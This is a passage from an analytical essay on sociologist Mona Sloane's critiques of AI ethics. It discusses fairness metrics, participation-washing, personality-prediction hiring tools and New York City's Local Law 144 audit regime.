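Sloane's later work is less dismissive of ethics than the word "smokescreen" suggests. Her CV lists a January 2020 article called "Ethics Codes Are Not Enough to Curb the Danger of Bias", and the "not enough" in its title repeats the milder complaint in her 2018 post. She and Janina Zakrzewski then studied how people in German AI start-ups understood ethics and worked it into their routines. They presented the results in 2022 at the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

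Sloane and Zakrzewski used social practice theory, which focuses more on shared routines and their meanings than on individual choices. They divided "ethical AI" into principles, needs, narratives, materializations and "cultural genealogies", meaning the local history behind a firm's idea of what is ethical. They advised that new measures "stick" better when they preserve the meaning of what people already do.

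This softens her earlier view of what ethics can achieve inside a company, because there would be no point in building reforms on ethics if it were a smokescreen. She still objects to treating ethics as a cure-all. Her advice also carries a risk that Green had pointed out. A reform designed to fit a firm's existing habits is a lot like the practice the firm is "not yet doing" but "capable of doing", and it may leave the business model unchanged. A young company without many lobbyists may be easier to change than Google, but research on how its staff understand ethics cannot show whether the people affected by its products are better off.

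Sloane has since begun to make the general case for sociology. As of October 2025, she had two works forthcoming on the subject: "Why AI Needs Sociology", an article with the sociologist Jenny Davis, and *Predicted: How AI Is Restructuring Social Life*, a book from the University of California Press. Davis had already shown that strong moral demands can be part of a sociological approach. In 2021 she and two colleagues proposed "algorithmic reparation", which would use algorithms to redress past wrongs, whereas most fairness researchers try to treat groups equally.

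### Fairness as a category error

Narayanan approaches the dispute from the technical side in a chapter of a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI. He spent five years co-writing a textbook on fairness in machine learning and calls the experience an "exercise in disillusionment". He thinks calling an algorithm fair is a category error, because it attributes fairness to the wrong kind of thing. In his view, fairness belongs to the whole arrangement in which somebody uses the algorithm, including the staff, the rules and the chances of appeal.

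He cites a study of Kentucky, where introducing risk scores for defendants helped white people more than black people. Black and white defendants in the same county saw similar gains, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban areas did. The scores were not more biased than the judges had been, and testing the algorithm alone could not have revealed the cause of the disparity.

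Narayanan also explains depoliticization differently from Green. He writes that companies did co-opt the fairness movement, but that reformers had their own reasons to avoid politics. Arguments about redistribution in the United States are partisan and rarely make progress. Presenting the same aims as a technical problem, or as the mere enforcement of existing discrimination law, seemed to offer a way to avoid those arguments. Narayanan calls this depoliticization "a mirage", because someone still has to decide how strong a correction to apply, and opponents will object once they notice that the decision depends on values.

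This counts against blaming the ethics boom entirely on business. It supports Sloane's wish to talk openly about inequality, but it also suggests that changing public opinion will be harder than talking. Narayanan points out that redistributive policies remain broadly unpopular with Americans, and he criticizes fairness researchers for avoiding the slow work of persuading the public.

He does credit the movement with some repairs. Amazon scrapped a tool for screening job applications that was biased against women, and a British police force changed a tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He admits it is "hard to test empirically" whether small repairs like these delay deeper reform. This lack of evidence also weakens the charge that talk of ethics is a smokescreen.

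Narayanan's most searching example is COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the score labelled black people high risk at nearly twice the rate of white people. Narayanan asks what we would think if there had been no disparity. Courts would still be using the score to jail people for crimes they might commit. Someone analysing inequality could ask which neighbourhoods those people came from, but would have little to object to if courts detained rich and poor at equal rates. Deciding what the state owes each defendant would still take the kind of moral reasoning that Bietti defends.

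Numbers can help even there. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays so harmful that, by Stevenson and Mayson's estimate, no existing risk tool could identify anyone dangerous enough to justify detention.

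## From ethics to participation and audits, 2020–2026

If ethics codes and fairness metrics don't change who has power, two other remedies look more promising. Companies can let the people a system affects help design it, or let someone audit the finished system. Sloane wrote about both from 2020 onwards, and asked much the same questions as before about who has power over the system and what the remedy leaves unchanged.

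### Work, consultation and justice

In 2020 the organizers of a machine learning workshop asked for papers on "more democratic, cooperative, and participatory" systems. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, called this an honourable goal but warned against "participation-washing", or using the involvement of affected people to legitimize a system they have little power over. In their examples from other fields, development agencies had used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes, and urban planners had held consultations that made unjust plans look legitimate.

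They described three kinds of participation. The broadest, participation as work, includes people who may not know they are taking part. ImageNet, the dataset behind much of modern image recognition, consists of millions of photographs that ordinary people put online. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, labelled them. Web users do similar work when they classify photographs to pass a reCAPTCHA, the test that separates humans from bots, and like the people who supplied and labelled ImageNet's photographs, they have no say in what the resulting software is for.

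The revised 2022 version of *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, by Sloane, Moss and colleagues, added a case that bears on fairness metrics. After critics complained that datasets underrepresented some groups, which makes systems less accurate for them, Google sent contractors into the streets to collect selfies from members of minority groups, with small rewards for signing a consent form. More varied faces could well even out the error rates, but the people photographed had no influence over who would use the software, or on whom.

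Participation as consultation means short projects in which experts ask for people's views, as architects and planners do in workshops. Some cities now require such a workshop before approving a project, but the experts can ignore what residents say.

Participation as justice means a long partnership that gives people more control over their own lives. It also includes resistance, as when a residents' association in Brooklyn fought its landlord's plan to install facial recognition at the entrances. The residents wanted the landlord to drop the system rather than improve it, an option that Greene and colleagues had found missing from most statements on AI ethics.

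The main objection in both versions is to scale, which in the software industry means selling the same product in more and more places at little extra cost. Suppose a firm designs a benefits form with welfare claimants in one city, and they persuade it to add a way to report a hospital stay. The firm then sells the form to thirty other cities, where the rules differ and many claimants speak other languages. Nobody in those cities helped design the form, but the firm can still advertise it as designed with claimants. Consulting people in all thirty cities would use up much of the profit that made expansion attractive.

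This seems right about the incentives, but participation in one place can still be useful elsewhere. A way to report a hospital stay, for example, would be useful in all thirty cities.

The recommendations are less convincing. Sloane and her co-authors say that "design justice" in a company is almost an oxymoron, and then advise the field to make participation as justice "genuine and long term". If design justice is impossible in a company, companies can't use that advice. They also want companies to ask users for consent, let them opt out and pay those who contribute. These measures would make a real difference to a Mechanical Turk worker, but would do less for a driver whose phone supplies traffic data to Google Maps. One driver's data are worth very little, and a small payment would give the driver no say in how Google uses the data.

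### When participants keep control

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues were more hopeful in *Power to the People?* (2022), which they presented at the same conference as the revised version of Sloane's paper. Six of the seven authors worked for Google or its sister company DeepMind, though they too worried about industry's influence on calls for participation.

The two groups disagree about what participation is. Birhane and colleagues hold that people participate only if they know they are doing so, and that participation differs from labour and consultation, so two of Sloane's three kinds hardly count. This narrow definition makes it harder for a company to call data collection participatory, while the wider one draws attention to people whose work would otherwise go unnoticed. Both aims are reasonable, and the definition matters less than whether the people involved can change or stop anything.

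In two of Birhane's cases, they could. Masakhane is an online community in which more than 400 people from over 20 countries worked on machine translation for African languages that the field had neglected. Members chose their own roles and voted on meeting agendas. They produced 46 benchmarks, covering translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. Participation reached this scale because speakers of each language did the work for that language, without anyone taking a finished product from one place and selling it in another.

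In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language over ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. Companies wanted the recordings, but the community refused to share them and drew up rules requiring any technology made from the data to primarily benefit Māori people.

Masakhane shares its data openly, so a large company can use it to improve its own products and give nothing back, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. The Māori speakers had more power because they kept the data. Sloane and colleagues also thought Indigenous control of data was promising, so the critics and the optimists agree about which case is strongest.

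Birhane and colleagues also identify limits to participation. The worst-off people often lack the time or contacts to take part, the benefits are hard to measure, and a company's workshop cannot replace a democratic decision about, say, policing. Sloane returned to the subject in 2024 with "Controversies, contradiction, and 'participation' in AI", an article in *Big Data & Society*. The quotation marks around "participation" suggest that she still had doubts about how people were using the word.

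### What an audit can miss

The journalist Hilke Schellmann tested software that scored job candidates' English in automated phone interviews. It produced a score even when the candidate spoke only German or Chinese. An auditor could compare men's and women's scores, find no difference, and declare the software unbiased.

In an algorithm audit, the maker of an automated system or an outside party checks the system against a stated standard. In a 2021 op-ed, *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap*, Sloane called auditing "potentially impactful" but complained that nobody had clearly defined it. She warned that audits could become "toothless reputation polishers" or, worse, legitimize technologies that should not exist because they rest on "dangerous pseudoscience".

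Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, examined hiring software, including a tool that judges candidates' trustworthiness from their faces in a video interview. Its makers assume that expressions reveal a person's inner state, and that this state predicts job performance. Research has largely failed to support either assumption. It makes little sense to ask whether such a tool works "as intended" when the intention itself is mistaken. Consistent scores would not show that the tool measures trustworthiness, just as repeatable skull measurements reveal nothing about honesty.

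They also pointed out that employers often use several tools in sequence. Suppose one tool invites 900 men and 100 women to apply, and a second tool approves a tenth of each group. An audit of the second tool would show equal approval rates, but the hiring manager would see 90 men and 10 women.

To catch such problems, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury proposed a table that records each tool's name, the stage of hiring at which employers use it, its goal, its data, how it works, and the assumption that makes it seem useful. A seventh entry, "epistemological roots", records where that assumption came from and what critics have said about it. They filled in the table for four products. One of these, Pymetrics, scored applicants on how they played games, on the assumption that this predicts success at work. The three researchers traced this assumption to eugenics and its belief that ability is innate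 and tests can reveal it.

The history in this last entry gives an auditor a reason to doubt the assumption, but someone still has to test the tool, because a test's origins, shameful or respectable, don't show whether it predicts performance.

### A blank résumé with a personality

Sloane helped to run such a test, as part of a team that included Schellmann. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) examines Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer a candidate's personality from a résumé or an online profile and help employers rank candidates. Both use a scheme called DiSC, which scores people on dominance, influence, steadiness and a fourth trait, usually called conscientiousness. DiSC's own website says that its scores are "not recommended for pre-employment screening".

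The team tested an assumption the vendors had to make, that the same person gets roughly the same score regardless of the file format, whether the text comes from a résumé or LinkedIn, and when the software reads it. They did not test whether personality exists or predicts job performance. They recruited 94 graduate students at New York University, of whom 89 supplied résumés and 92 supplied LinkedIn profiles. They then made several versions of each résumé, changing as little as possible each time, and measured how closely the scores from different versions correlated, with 1 meaning a perfect correlation. Following a standard textbook on psychological measurement, they took 0.90 as the minimum for a test used to make decisions about individuals, and 0.95 as the desirable level.

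Both products often gave substantially different profiles for a person's résumé and LinkedIn page, although employers could rank one candidate's résumé against another's LinkedIn page. Crystal often scored the same résumé differently as a PDF and as plain text. Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product could count as a valid testing instrument.

They also found that Humantic AI stored the link between an email address and a LinkedIn profile. When they later submitted a document that was blank except for the email address, the software returned the same personality scores as before.

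The sample was small and young, and only 3 per cent of it was black, so it provides little evidence about how the products treat different groups. These limits matter less for the main finding, because saving a résumé in another format should not change anyone's personality score.

This audit resembles the kind Sloane had warned about, since it checks the products' consistency without testing their scientific premise. Failure was enough to discredit them as tests, because an unreliable test cannot be valid. If they had passed, however, they might still have been measuring nothing relevant to the job, and a vendor could have advertised the result as proof of quality. Sloane objects to audits whose good results people read as approval of the whole product, not to auditing as such.

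### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 offers a test of her warnings. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must commission an independent audit of it every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

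The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), auditors must also report figures for combinations of race and sex. Such an audit would therefore catch a system like the imaginary one described earlier, whose unfairness to black women did not show in separate tests by race and by gender.

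But a tool that chose applicants by tossing a coin would also do very well. The audit does not have to show that the tool measures anything relevant to the job. The rules also leave open whether the auditor examines one tool or the whole hiring process, so an imbalance of 90 men to 10 women could go unnoticed. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require an employer that finds a disparity to correct it. When the law was still a bill, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury warned that it might give unscrupulous companies "a bureaucratic shield".

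Few employers have published audits. Researchers found only nineteen in the law's first six months, and the known total by early November 2024 was 116, still very low for a city of New York's size. These numbers do not prove that employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement, so an employer can avoid the audit by saying that it gives a recruiter's opinion equal weight.

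The enforcing agency was poorly equipped to challenge such answers. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told a city council committee that DCWP had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. She also said the agency had not received many complaints.

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement, and it suggests one reason for the silence. Three-quarters of the reviewers' test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. All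 32 had already published audits, so the comparison leaves out employers that published none.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

This evidence supports "toothless" better than "reputation polishers". To show that audits lend bad tools legitimacy, a critic would need evidence that employers or applicants trusted a tool because of its audit, which is hard to find when so few audits exist. Some of the worst failures were also ordinary ones, such as misrouted phone calls, which a city can fix without settling any question about power or pseudoscience.

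New York City may now be enforcing its law on automated hiring tools more strictly. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reports that the city agency has more money and staff, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has brought a tougher style from the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Stricter enforcement would test Sloane's more serious worry, because the law would still allow the coin toss even if everyone obeyed it.

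### How much the 2019 paper anticipated

Sloane's 2018 post included a citizen jury and algorithm audits in its list of "ethical AI" proposals, so she knew of both remedies before the Berlin paper. But the post only lists them and contains neither of her later criticisms.

The link to the participation paper is more direct. Sloane and colleagues repeat the charge that the hype around "ethical AI" served as a "smokescreen", citing earlier work by Sloane. They add "despite good intentions", which makes the charge about effects rather than motives.

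Their warning about participation also draws on research into international development and on Sloane's studies of inequality in design. Sherry Arnstein raised the same worry in 1969, when she wrote that participation without a redistribution of power lets powerful people claim to have considered every side while only some sides benefit. Someone could therefore have reached the same view of a corporate workshop without reading about AI ethics.

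The textual evidence is thinner for audits, since the hiring paper cites Sloane's 2021 op-ed but not *Inequality Is the Name of the Game*. Still, an auditor who asks where a tool's idea of "personality" came from is doing something close to the 2019 pillar on classification, and one who interviews developers is studying human agency in design. These resemblances are easy to see in hindsight and could equally come from Sloane's training as a sociologist.

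Much of the later work is new. The abstract of the 2019 paper does not discuss unpaid labour by users or the economics of scale. It is also about discrimination, whereas the hiring research raises the possibility that a tool measures nothing. An employer who rejects people because of meaningless scores wrongs them even if the rejections affect every group equally. Sloane had also begun to supply methods others could use. Rhea and colleagues released the software for their stability test, so anyone with suitable data can run it on another product.
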